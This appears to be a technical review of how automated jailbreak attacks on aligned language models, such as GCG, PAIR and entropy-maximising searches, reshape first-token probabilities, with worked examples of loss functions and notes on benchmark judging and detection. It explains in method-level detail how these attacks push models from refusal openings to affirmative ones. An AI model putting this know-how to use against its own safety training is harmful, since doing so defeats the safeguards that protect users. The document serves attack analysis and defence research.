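# How jailbreak optimisation concentrates next-token probability, and what that means for attack success and detection

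## Next-token probabilities and how their concentration is measured

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and one of those tokens becomes the next in the answer. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for harmful material, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, but researchers have since built programs that search for them. As an intermediate goal, many of these programs look for a prompt that makes the model likely to begin its answer with a chosen phrase, usually one that agrees to help.

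Optimising a jailbreak prompt can leave a single token with almost all of the probability at the start of the answer. This concentration might be part of what makes the attacks succeed. It might also make them detectable, because whoever runs the model can read its probabilities as it answers. The measurements on both points conflict, and nearly all come from open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Optimised prompts raise the probability of the most likely first token on some models and lower it on others. Interpreting these results requires knowing which quantity each study measured and under what settings.

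### From logits to text

The last layer of the network gives each token i a raw score, its logit zᵢ. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Next-token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of the gap between their logits. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the top logit by 3 increases that token's probability to 0.98, and raising it by another 3 increases the probability to 0.999. The second increase has less effect because the other tokens have only about 0.02 of probability left to lose.

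A decoding rule then turns probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Most software lets the user reshape the distribution before the draw. Temperature divides all logits by a constant, which sharpens the distribution if the constant is below 1 and flattens it if above 1. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A published probability or entropy may therefore describe either the model's own distribution or a reshaped version, and the two can differ considerably.

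### Hand-written and optimised jailbreaks

People who write jailbreaks by hand try a role-play, a fictional frame or an argument and check how the model responds. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call these attacks heuristic and distinguish them from optimisation-based attacks, in which a program revises the prompt to optimise a numerical objective. Some of these programs change individual tokens, while others rewrite the whole prompt.

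Three attack families recur in the literature. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), introduced by *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), uses the model's gradients to find an adversarial suffix, a string appended to the request to make the model likely to begin its reply affirmatively. AutoDAN, from *AutoDAN* (2023), uses a genetic algorithm to evolve prompts that still read as natural language. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), uses a second language model to rewrite a readable prompt based on a judge's score, and needs access only to the target model's replies.

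GCG tries to make the model begin its reply with an affirmative opening, called the target prefix. It minimises the negative log-probability of that prefix, a loss called the target-likelihood objective. The intuition in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks* was that if agreement is the model's most likely opening, the model will probably go on to answer. PAIR has no such term, because its score comes from a judge that reads the finished reply. A PAIR prompt may still concentrate the first-token distribution, but only as a by-product.

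*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak attempt as a chain in which an attacker supplies a prompt, a target model answers, and a judge labels the answer harmful or not. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests whose answers are labelled harmful. ASR@n allows n sampled responses per request and counts the request as a success if any of them is labelled harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) notes that if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts. Allowing more attempts can also change which attack ranks higher. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a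 lower ASR than another with one attempt per request, but a higher ASR with fifteen.

Part of this effect comes directly from how spread out the model's distribution is. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examined why success rates had jumped in earlier work when researchers varied the decoding settings, sampling 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 decoding configurations. It attributes the gain to taking the best of many samples under high-entropy settings, which leave many continuations possible, rather than to any particular configuration.

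The choice of judge matters at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with the same 50 requests. Translating the requests into low-resource languages had a 96.0% success rate when any reply without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% when a larger model, Qwen3-30B, graded the replies against written criteria. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final replies just translated the request back into English. Keyword judging is especially unreliable for attacks that optimise the opening of a response, because replacing a refusal phrase with an agreeable one makes the reply much more likely to pass, whatever the rest of it contains.

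Detection studies report a different number, the AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen benign prompt. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a lower value means that attacks usually score below benign prompts. For example, if first-token confidence is the score and the AUC is 0.2, the model is usually less confident on attacks, and reversing the sign of the score would give an AUC of 0.8.

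### Measures of concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the largest probability in the distribution. For the first token of the response, this is the first-token confidence, whichever token has it. This measure ignores how the remaining probability is spread across the other tokens.

Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, takes the whole distribution into account and is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one token has probability 1 and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Its exponential, exp(H), is easier to picture because it gives the effective number of options. This is 5 for five equally likely tokens and less than 5 when their probabilities are unequal.

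A token's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), compare its probability p with the combined probability of all other tokens. For the top token, log-odds carry the same information as the probability but have no upper limit. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to log-odds of 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. If a token's logit rises by 1 and the other logits stay the same, its log-odds rise by exactly 1, even when its probability is so close to 1 that it barely changes.

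Two small distributions show how far the measures can part company.

| | Distribution A | Distribution B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6, and ten tokens at 0.04 each |
| Top-token probability | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Log-odds of the top token | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.67 | 1.59 |
| Effective number of options | 1.96 | 4.92 |

In A the model has two likely continuations, while in B it has one likely continuation and many unlikely ones. Entropy distinguishes these cases, but top probability and log-odds do not. The range of possible entropy for a given top probability narrows as concentration grows. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, entropy can lie anywhere from 0.67 to 4.82 nats when the top probability is 0.6, but only between 0.06 and 0.16 nats when it is 0.99. Top probability and entropy therefore agree close to full concentration, but in the middle range two studies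 can report the same change differently depending on which measure they use.

The branching factor extends the idea from one token to a whole response. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) take the entropy H of the distribution over complete responses, divide it by the length N and exponentiate to get B = exp(H/N). They interpret B as the effective number of plausible next tokens at an average step. Because B is an average, it does not show where in the response the choices lie, which is rather important for attacks on the opening. In their example, a two-token language with two equally likely tokens at each step has the same branching factor, 2, as one with four equally likely tokens at the first step and no choice at the second.

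Access to the model also limits what a researcher can compute. An open-weight model provides the full distribution, but some commercial interfaces return log-probabilities for only a limited set of tokens. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) handles this by adding one artificial "other" token that holds the missing probability. The resulting entropy is slightly too low because many tokens are counted as one. In the table, merging the ten small tokens of B in this way would turn B into A.

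### Quantities that look like concentration

A token can be the most likely without holding most of the probability. If a hundred tokens share the distribution almost evenly, one with a probability of 0.011 can still be the most likely, and greedy decoding will pick it every time. Identical output on repeated greedy runs is therefore not evidence of a concentrated distribution. An attack under greedy decoding needs its target token to be the most likely at each step by any margin, while under sampling the size of the margin also matters.

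A concentrated distribution also doesn't mean that the model is right. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) examined factual questions that Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B answered correctly when asked directly but incorrectly when the prompt was worded differently. Between 9% and 43% of those wrong answers came with high certainty. Training can also concentrate the distribution when a question has no right answer. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that when models had to pick a number, instruction tuning (further training on examples of following instructions) lowered the entropy of the choice in every pair of base and tuned models tested, sometimes to the point of determinism, and that the most likely number differed from model to model. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) similarly finds that instruction tuning reduces entropy but makes models worse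 at predicting text as measured by log loss, which penalises giving low probability to the text that actually follows.

Perplexity is easier to confuse with first-token confidence because it is also an exponentiated average. The perplexity of a text is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of its tokens, so it measures how improbable the text is under the model. Applied to a prompt, it describes the input, whereas first-token confidence describes the model's prediction for a token that has not yet been generated. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) notes that unconstrained optimisation typically yields gibberish with high perplexity. The next-token distribution after such gibberish can still have one dominant token. Harmless input can also have high perplexity, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*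 (2025) lists code, web addresses and mathematics among the types of text for which this is naturally the case.

### Aligned models start out concentrated

A chat model's next-token probabilities are already concentrated before it receives an optimised prompt. Developers take a base model, trained only to predict text, and align it with instruction tuning and usually some form of training on human preferences, which removes most of the spread in its next-token probabilities.

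Yang and colleagues measured how much alignment reduces the branching factor by comparing base and aligned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, at sizes from 8 to 70 billion parameters. The prompts covered multiple-choice questions, constrained writing, news, stories and random characters. For each prompt they sampled 50 responses at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9, using the official chat format for the aligned models. Alignment reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall. The largest reduction was about tenfold, from about 12 to 1.2, at the first positions of the response, where the branching factor tends to be highest. Model size, model generation and the amount of detail in the prompt all had less effect than alignment.

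The direction of the finding is solid, but the absolute values need more caution. Fifty samples miss some of the rare branches, so the estimates are lower bounds, as Yang and colleagues point out. The estimates also depend on how a model splits text into tokens, which makes ratios within a model family more reliable than comparisons between families. With p at 0.9, top-p trimming counts a step at which one token holds 0.9 of the probability as a step with no choice, just like a step at which it holds 0.9999. The measure can therefore show that aligned models are concentrated but not how extreme the concentration gets, a limitation that matters particularly for jailbreaks. The size of the gap between base and aligned models also depends on the setting. On science and engineering questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was nearly the same for Llama-3-70B (1.31) and its aligned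 version (1.28).

It is less clear which stage of training is responsible. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, Yang and colleagues attribute a 42.3% drop to supervised fine-tuning on example answers and a 20.5% drop to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they attribute 14.9% to supervised fine-tuning and 25.6% to DPO. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) tested another model, Zephyr, at the same stages on 200 questions and found that DPO lowered the average entropy per token by 34%, from 1.175 to 0.776. This calculation uses only the ten most likely tokens at each step, so it also leaves out less likely tokens.

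None of these tasks consists of harmful requests, which are where an attack begins. *Steering Away from Refusal* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026) examines the distribution over the first response token for both harmful and benign prompts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It reports that when the models refuse, the probability concentrates on a few words such as "I", "Sorry" and "As". It also scores how similar the distributions are from one prompt to the next. Harmful prompts scored 0.975 on Llama, 0.914 on Phi and 0.741 on Qwen3, while benign prompts scored 0.566, 0.538 and 0.521. The formula cannot return less than 0.5, so the benign scores are near the minimum. These scores measure agreement between prompts, not the probability of the top token. A model that was nearly certain of its first word on every benign prompt would still score low if that word changed each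 time, and a flat distribution that never changed would score 1.

Counts of the words that models produce fit the same pattern. All of the refusals that Gu and colleagues collected from Llama2-7B-chat, over 50 harmful queries, began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill". On a larger set of 330 harmful instructions, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT with "I am unable" in 96.7%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that 100% of refusals began with "I cannot" in one benchmark and 86% with "I can't" in another. These counts don't give the probability for any single prompt, since a model that always picks the most likely token would start every refusal with "I"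 even if its probability were only 0.6. But together with the first-token distributions, they are strong evidence that refusals start in a narrow and predictable way, at least in models of this size.

A narrow distribution still leaves a little probability on other outputs, so a model that is very likely to refuse on each draw can occasionally respond differently. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak, 100 times each, at temperature 0.8. For half of the requests, the Qwen3-30B judge classified at least one of the 100 answers as harmful, although some of the answers were incoherent or off-topic.

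An attack that aims for an affirmative opening therefore has to shift probability that is already concentrated on the opening of a refusal. Suppose that after a harmful request "I" has a first-token probability of 0.95 and "Sure" has 0.001. If a suffix raises the logit of "Sure" and leaves the other logits unchanged, the highest first-token probability initially falls. It reaches about 0.49 when the two words are equally likely, then rises as "Sure" becomes more likely than "I". Raising "Sure" to 0.99 requires increasing its log-odds by about 11.5. A suffix that only makes the two words about equally likely leaves the distribution less concentrated than a plain refusal would, but raising "Sure" far enough can make it more concentrated.

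## Why maximising the likelihood of a target concentrates probability

Adversarial suffix attacks use different search methods, but *Snare* (2026) notes that they typically minimise the same target-likelihood objective as GCG. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) averages this objective over many requests to find one suffix for all of them.

The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the loss has one term per target token, and each term depends on the next-token distribution at one position. A single term is enough to show why lowering the loss concentrates probability, though targets of several tokens also raise the question of where in the response the concentration occurs.

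### The loss and its gradient

Let t be the target token, p its probability and L = −ln p its loss. Call every other token a rival, and let S be the sum of exp(zⱼ) over the rivals. The softmax gives p = exp(zₜ) / (exp(zₜ) + S), so the odds p / (1 − p) equal exp(zₜ) / S, and the log-odds are m = zₜ − ln S. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(zₜ) gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

and therefore

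L = −ln p = ln(1 + exp(−m))

The other tokens affect the loss only through their total probability. A target token with probability 0.3 has a loss of 1.20 whether the other 0.7 is on one refusal word or spread across thousands of unrelated tokens.

The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each logit rises. Putting the softmax into −ln p gives L = −zₜ + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Raising zⱼ changes the second term at the rate exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ), which is pⱼ. The first term changes only if the logit is the target's own, and then at the rate −1. Hence

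∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ − yⱼ

where yⱼ is 1 for the target and 0 for every rival. In other words, the gradient is the vector of probabilities minus a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the target's place and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient. It raises the target's logit in proportion to 1 − p and lowers each rival's in proportion to that rival's own probability.

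The logit of the most probable rival therefore falls fastest. If a refusal word has a probability of 0.98 and another rival 0.018, the refusal word's logit falls 54 times as fast as the other's. The formula applies to any token, so the most probable rival need not be a refusal word. Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) noticed in *PAL* that Llama-2-7B strongly tends to begin its response with a space, which made it markedly harder to force a word into the first position.

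Adding one nat of log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.72, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting point. The same nat can raise a target's probability from 0.002 to 0.005 or from 0.45 to 0.69. An attack that gains log-odds at a steady rate will therefore barely change the probability for a long time, then give the target most of the probability within a few steps, then make little further difference near 1. Early progress is much easier to see in the loss. While the probability p is small, the loss L is close to −m, where m is the log-odds, so each nat of log-odds removes almost a full nat of loss. When p is close to 1, L is close to exp(−m), and each further nat divides the remaining loss by about 2.72.

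Log-odds also show how much an attack must raise a target's odds. *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) reports that, for one harmful request, Llama-3-8B gave "Here" a first-token probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶ and "Sure" a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Neither word would appear in practice, but their log-odds are −12.4 and −32.5. To reach even odds, "Sure" would need 20 nats more than "Here", which is a further 500-million-fold increase in its odds.

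The loss also keeps falling towards zero as the target's probability approaches 1. It is about 0.105 at a probability of 0.9, 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. The objective therefore ranks a suffix that gives the target a probability of 0.999 above one that gives it 0.99, even though greedy decoding produces the same first token in both cases and sampling almost always does.

### A worked example

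Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful request with one of three tokens: a refusal word with probability 0.98, the target with probability 0.002, or one other token with probability 0.018. The target's log-odds are −6.2. Each search step raises the target's logit, and therefore its log-odds, by 1 nat and leaves the other two logits unchanged.

| Nats added | Refusal word | Target | Other token | Entropy (nats) | Loss |
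|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.10 | 6.21 |
| 2 | 0.968 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.17 | 4.23 |
| 4 | 0.885 | 0.099 | 0.016 | 0.40 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 0.757 | 0.229 | 0.014 | 0.61 | 1.47 |
| 6 | 0.543 | 0.447 | 0.010 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.307 | 0.687 | 0.006 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.141 | 0.857 | 0.003 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.978 | 0.000 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The loss falls at every step, while entropy rises until about the sixth step and then returns almost to its starting value. The distribution starts concentrated, spreads out, and then concentrates again, as the effective number of options goes from 1.1 to 2.1 and back to 1.1. Comparing only the entropy at the beginning and end would show hardly any change, although the model has gone from almost certain refusal to an almost certain affirmative opening.

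First-token confidence falls and then recovers, as in the earlier example of "I" and "Sure". A prompt from the eighth step would leave the model less confident than the plain request does (0.86 against 0.98), while one from a twelfth step would leave it more confident (0.997). Published measurements may therefore disagree partly because some searches got further than others, although we can't tell from the example whether this explains any particular disagreement.

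If only the target's logit is raised, the refusal word stays 54 times as likely as the other token. Gradient descent on all three logits lowers the refusal word's logit much faster than the other token's. With very small steps, the other token's probability climbs from 0.018 to about 0.12 before falling, and entropy peaks at about 0.97 nats instead of 0.74. The peak is higher because unrelated tokens can pick up some of the probability that the refusal word loses. Both paths end with nearly all the probability on the target.

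### Where real searches depart from the derivation

An attacker controls only the prompt, although the derivation treats the logits as if the attacker could set them directly. Changing one token of a suffix shifts every logit in the vocabulary at once, and the loss depends on the net change in m. For small changes, this is the rise in the target's logit minus the weighted average rise in its rivals' logits, where each rival's weight is its share of the non-target probability.

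A suffix that makes the model more likely to agree will probably raise the probability of several agreeable openings together. Suppose "Sure" and "Here" start out equally unlikely and a suffix raises both logits by the same amount. However large the increase, neither word's probability can exceed 0.5, and entropy can't fall below 0.69 nats once the two words have displaced the refusal. To concentrate the distribution further, the search has to find a suffix that raises the target's logit relative to those of other agreeable openings as well as refusals.

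The search also can't take steps of arbitrary size, because a suffix consists of whole tokens. An attack evaluates a finite set of candidates and keeps a good one. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes GCG as strictly greedy and heavily dependent on local gradient information, and warns that it can therefore settle on a poor suffix. A run may stall with the target's probability p at 0.6 because none of the candidates it tries does better, even though a higher p would still lower the loss.

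Gradients matter less to this search than the derivation might suggest. Sitawarin and colleagues compared two versions of an improved GCG on Llama-2-7B, one that picked candidates using gradients and one that picked them at random. The gradient version succeeded on 94% of requests and the random version on 78%, so they called gradients only moderately useful. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) found a similar result. They ranked 14 search methods by the lowest target-likelihood loss each one reached on four open-weight models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. GCG had an average rank of about 4.5, compared with about 5 for a method that replaced the gradient with random numbers, and the difference was not statistically significant.

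The argument about where the loss has its minimum still holds despite these results, because a search without gradients also compares candidates by their loss and so favours whichever one gives the target more probability. But the results do mean that the gradient formula doesn't reliably predict the path a search takes. The worked example idealises that path by using the same gain in log-odds at every step, whereas a real run can gain several nats from one replacement and then nothing from the next fifty.

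The gradient shrinks as p approaches 1. Its size at the target's logit is 1 − p, which in the worked example falls from 0.998 at the start to 0.02 after ten steps. With a single target token, this needn't matter much to a method that uses gradients only to rank possible replacements, because scaling all the scores by the same factor doesn't change their order. With several target tokens, a token that is already nearly certain contributes a much smaller gradient than one that is still unlikely. Raising a token's probability from 0.98 to 0.999 lowers its loss by only 0.02, so the search will accept a replacement that forgoes this gain, or slightly lowers the token's probability, if it produces a larger improvement elsewhere in the prefix.

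Finally, a run may end long before the loss approaches zero. Tan and colleagues describe GCG as repeating its steps until it reaches a preset limit or the model shows the targeted behaviour. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) instead describes standard GCG as running for a fixed number of steps and then generating one greedy response. The stopping rule affects how concentrated the next-token distribution is under the finished prompt. Under greedy decoding, the target appears as soon as it is the most likely token, which in the worked example happens between the sixth and seventh steps, close to the peak in entropy. An attack that checks for success at every step could therefore stop near this peak, whereas one with a fixed number of steps would continue past it. As a result, two studies that report using GCG may have collected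 prompts from quite different stages of optimisation.

### Losses with other minima

Full concentration is a property of the target-likelihood loss, and attacks can make the same token more likely with losses that stop falling much earlier. Sitawarin and colleagues used a margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner had applied to image classifiers in 2017. For one target token it is

max(0, zᵣ − zₜ)

where r is the most likely rival. This is the amount by which the target's logit trails the leader's, and it is zero as soon as the target leads by any amount.

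While the margin loss is positive, its gradient is −1 for the target, +1 for the most likely non-target token and 0 for everything else. At the start of the worked example, the target-likelihood gradient is almost identical, at −0.998 for the target, 0.98 for the refusal word and 0.018 for the other token. The two gradients diverge as the target's probability approaches the refusal word's. By the time the probabilities are equal, the target-likelihood gradient has roughly halved, while the margin loss gradient stays the same size until that point and then drops to zero.

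Sitawarin and colleagues say the margin loss is appealing because it avoids vanishing gradients in the softmax. The derivation only partly supports this. The target-likelihood gradient is near its largest when the target is unlikely, which is when a large gradient is most useful to an attack. It vanishes only when the target is nearly certain, and by then the plain margin loss has no gradient either. The margin loss therefore has an advantage only as the target approaches the point where it becomes the most likely token, at least for gradients taken with respect to the logits.

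*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) uses a margin loss with an added confidence margin, which requires the target's log-probability to exceed that of its strongest rival by a set number of nats. If the required lead were 3 nats, for example, the target would have to be about 20 times as likely as that rival. With only one rival, the target would need a probability of at least 0.95. With twenty equally likely rivals, about 0.5 would be enough, because the loss compares the target with each rival separately. A margin loss therefore constrains concentration less tightly than the target-likelihood loss does.

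Thompson and Sklar kept the target-likelihood loss but replaced each token's loss with the larger of −ln p and −ln 0.6, to avoid spending effort on tokens that the search has already largely solved. Once a token's probability passes 0.6, its loss stays at 0.51 however much further the probability rises. Ben-Tov and Sharif describe the same rule as setting the loss to zero at that point. Both versions rank the candidates above the threshold the same way, because a constant has no gradient and adds the same amount to each of them.

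Applied to the worked example, these losses stop falling in very different places.

| Loss | Target probability where the loss stops falling | Entropy there (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Target likelihood | approaches 1 | approaches 0 |
| Margin, any lead | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Margin, lead of 3 nats | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Target likelihood, flat above 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Entropy-maximising | 0.33 | 1.10 |

The plain margin loss and the loss with a floor both go flat near the most diffuse point of the path. An attack that uses either could replace the refusal and leave the first token barely more predictable than a coin toss. Beyond that point, the loss for the first token no longer rewards further change, but a replacement that the search makes to improve a later target token may still carry the first one well past its threshold.

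Thompson and Sklar's main proposal was a different objective, which trains the attack to make the model's output distribution match that of a copy fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. If q is the copy's distribution, held fixed, the gradient of the cross-entropy is pⱼ − qⱼ. The target-likelihood objective is the special case in which q puts all its probability on one token, which gives the one-hot vector in the earlier formula. The loss is lowest when p equals q, so the optimum is exactly as concentrated as the copy's distribution. If the copy divides its probability among four openings, a model that matches it perfectly will do the same.

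Beyer and colleagues went further and removed the target. Their loss is the negative entropy of the first-token distribution, so minimising it spreads probability more evenly across tokens. They restrict the distribution to allowed tokens because the search could otherwise give probability to control tokens, such as the one that ends a response. They reason that someone who can sample many responses needs only one to be harmful, and that a wide spread of openings makes unusual responses more likely.

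The gradient of this loss at logit j is pⱼ(ln pⱼ + H), where H is the entropy. Gradient descent lowers a token's logit if the token's negative log-probability is below the average, H, and raises it otherwise. At the start of the worked example, only the refusal word is below the average. The gradient at its logit is 0.083, about a twelfth of the 0.98 that the target-likelihood loss gives. The other token's logit rises nearly six times as much as the target's because that token starts with more probability.

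At first, then, maximising entropy and maximising the target's likelihood have a similar effect, since both take probability away from the refusal word. They conflict only once the distribution is diffuse. After that, the target-likelihood loss keeps falling as the target gains probability, while the entropy loss reaches its minimum when each of the three tokens has a probability of one third.

Raising the sampling temperature also spreads probability across more tokens, but it does so at every position. When Beyer and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B without a suffix, high temperatures quickly made the answers incoherent. The entropy loss spreads only the first token's distribution and leaves the rest of the answer to the model's usual distribution. Extending the loss to more tokens brought no improvement and sometimes also produced incoherent text.

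They also compared the first words of harmful answers obtained with each loss with the model's answers to similar but harmless requests. The entropy loss gave first words closer to those of the harmless answers, while prompts optimised for a target tended to produce the target text verbatim. One would expect this difference from the shapes of the losses, and it is separate from how often each loss leads to a harmful answer.

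### Loss curves from real attacks

The worked example implies that over a successful run, the first-token entropy should rise and then fall, while the target's probability climbs slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Testing this would take a record of the first-token distribution at each step of an attack. Several papers publish something close to this. Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, plot the loss against iterations on Llama-2-7B-Chat and find that it converges faster for some kinds of harmful request than for others. Sitawarin and colleagues plot loss and success together for Llama-2-7B. Ben-Tov and Sharif plot the loss of their 14 methods on all four models, with each curve averaging three runs on a single request.

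These curves all show the loss, but none shows the probability of the target's first token or the entropy of the first-token distribution, so they can't be used to test whether entropy rises and then falls as predicted.

A reported loss L puts a lower bound on the first token's probability, but the bound depends on whether the paper sums or averages the loss over the target's tokens. If L is a sum, no single token's loss can exceed it, so the first token's probability is at least exp(−L). If L is an average, one token's loss can be much larger than L. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran two implementations of GCG on Gemma-3-12B, with 15 requests and three runs of each, and report average final losses of 0.60 and 0.63. If 0.60 were a sum, the first token's probability would be at least 0.55. If it were an average over ten tokens, the total would be 6, and the lower bound would be only 0.0025.

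A loss of 0.60 corresponds to a probability of 0.55 for the whole prefix if it is a sum, or to a geometric mean of 0.55 per token if it is an average. Either way, a typical run ended well short of certainty. The loss also varied a lot between runs, with a reported spread of 0.38 around the mean of 0.60. The theoretical minimum at p = 1 is therefore a poor estimate of the loss this attack reaches on this model.

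*AmpleGCG* (2024) observed the gap between overall loss and first-token loss in practice. For suffixes that failed to jailbreak the model despite a low loss across the whole target, the loss was substantially higher on the first token than on later ones, and the model tended to start with a refusal word. The overall loss can therefore fall while the first-token distribution barely changes.

There is better evidence that lower loss brings the generated text closer to the target. Ben-Tov and Sharif measured how much the models' responses overlapped with the target text. Search methods that ranked better on loss also produced more overlap, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.96. But the comparison used results from the end of each method's run, so it provides little evidence about the order of events within a run.

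Beyer and colleagues come closest to tracking the output distribution over time. They stored the intermediate prompts from each attack, across 100 harmful requests and four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and sampled many responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7. During GCG runs, the share of responses that were not refusals increased, as expected if refusal openings are becoming less probable. But this share is pooled across requests, so it doesn't show whether the distribution for each request is diffuse or concentrated. If 40% of responses at some step are not refusals, the model might have a 40% chance of answering each request, which would mean diffuse distributions like those in the middle of the worked example. Or it might almost always answer 40 of the requests and almost always refuse the other 60, in which case every distribution would still be concentrated.

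## Where in the response the concentration falls

For a target prefix of several tokens, y₁ to yₙ, after a prompt x, the target-likelihood loss is

L = −Σₖ ln p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

Each term in the loss is computed with the earlier target tokens already in the response, whether or not the model would have produced them. This method, known as teacher forcing, allows an attack to compute all the target-token probabilities in one pass through the model. But when the model generates its own response, it reaches the fifth target token, for example, only if it has already produced the first four.

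### Two suffixes with the same loss

Suppose the target has ten tokens. Under suffix A, the first has a probability of 0.01 and each of the other nine has 0.99. Under suffix B, all ten have a probability of about 0.625.

| | Suffix A | Suffix B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per token | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Probability of the whole prefix | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Chance of sampling the first three target tokens | 0.01 | 0.24 |
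| Greedy decoding | misses the target at the first token | follows the target to the end |

The objective can't distinguish these two suffixes. Under B, every target token has more than half of the probability, so greedy decoding chooses it. Under A, the first target token has a probability of only 0.01, so another token almost certainly ranks higher. If that token is a refusal word, the nine near-certain predictions are for a response that the model never starts. First-token confidence could also be high under A, because the refusal word might hold nearly all of the remaining 0.99.

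Averaging the loss over a long target makes this harder to spot. Adding ten more tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, to suffix A's target halves the average loss to 0.24, although the first token's probability is unchanged. Such easily predicted tokens are common in practice. The targets in *AmpleGCG*, for example, restate the request after an affirmative opening, so the model can copy much of the later text from the prompt.

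For the failed low-loss suffixes mentioned earlier, the same paper gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the target text and recorded how each target token ranked among all possible next tokens. The target tokens ranked at or near the top from the second position onwards, but the first ranked much lower, so greedy decoding would have departed from the target immediately. The later tokens may have been less certain than with suffix A, since a token can rank first without having a probability close to 1.

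*AmpleGCG* reports that giving the first few tokens more weight in the loss did not fix the problem. This is unsurprising, because the unweighted objective already favours improving an unlikely token over a nearly certain one. The search probably stalled because it couldn't find replacements that made the first token more likely.

### Why the opening carries so much weight

The first target token is hard to reach partly because alignment changes the model most at the start of the response. Qi and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

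D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where p is the aligned model's next-token distribution and q is the base model's. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. They took 330 harmful instructions, paired each with a harmful answer, and fed both texts to base and aligned versions of Llama and Gemma models. At each position, they compared the two predictions given the answer so far. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, then, the aligned model predicts its continuation much as the base model would. This comparison doesn't measure concentration directly, since two models can agree on a flat distribution as well as on a sharp one.

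Changing only the opening of a response can greatly reduce how often a model gives harmful answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues made its response begin with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma-7B base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. These models had no safety training, but they had learned from ordinary text that a passage that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

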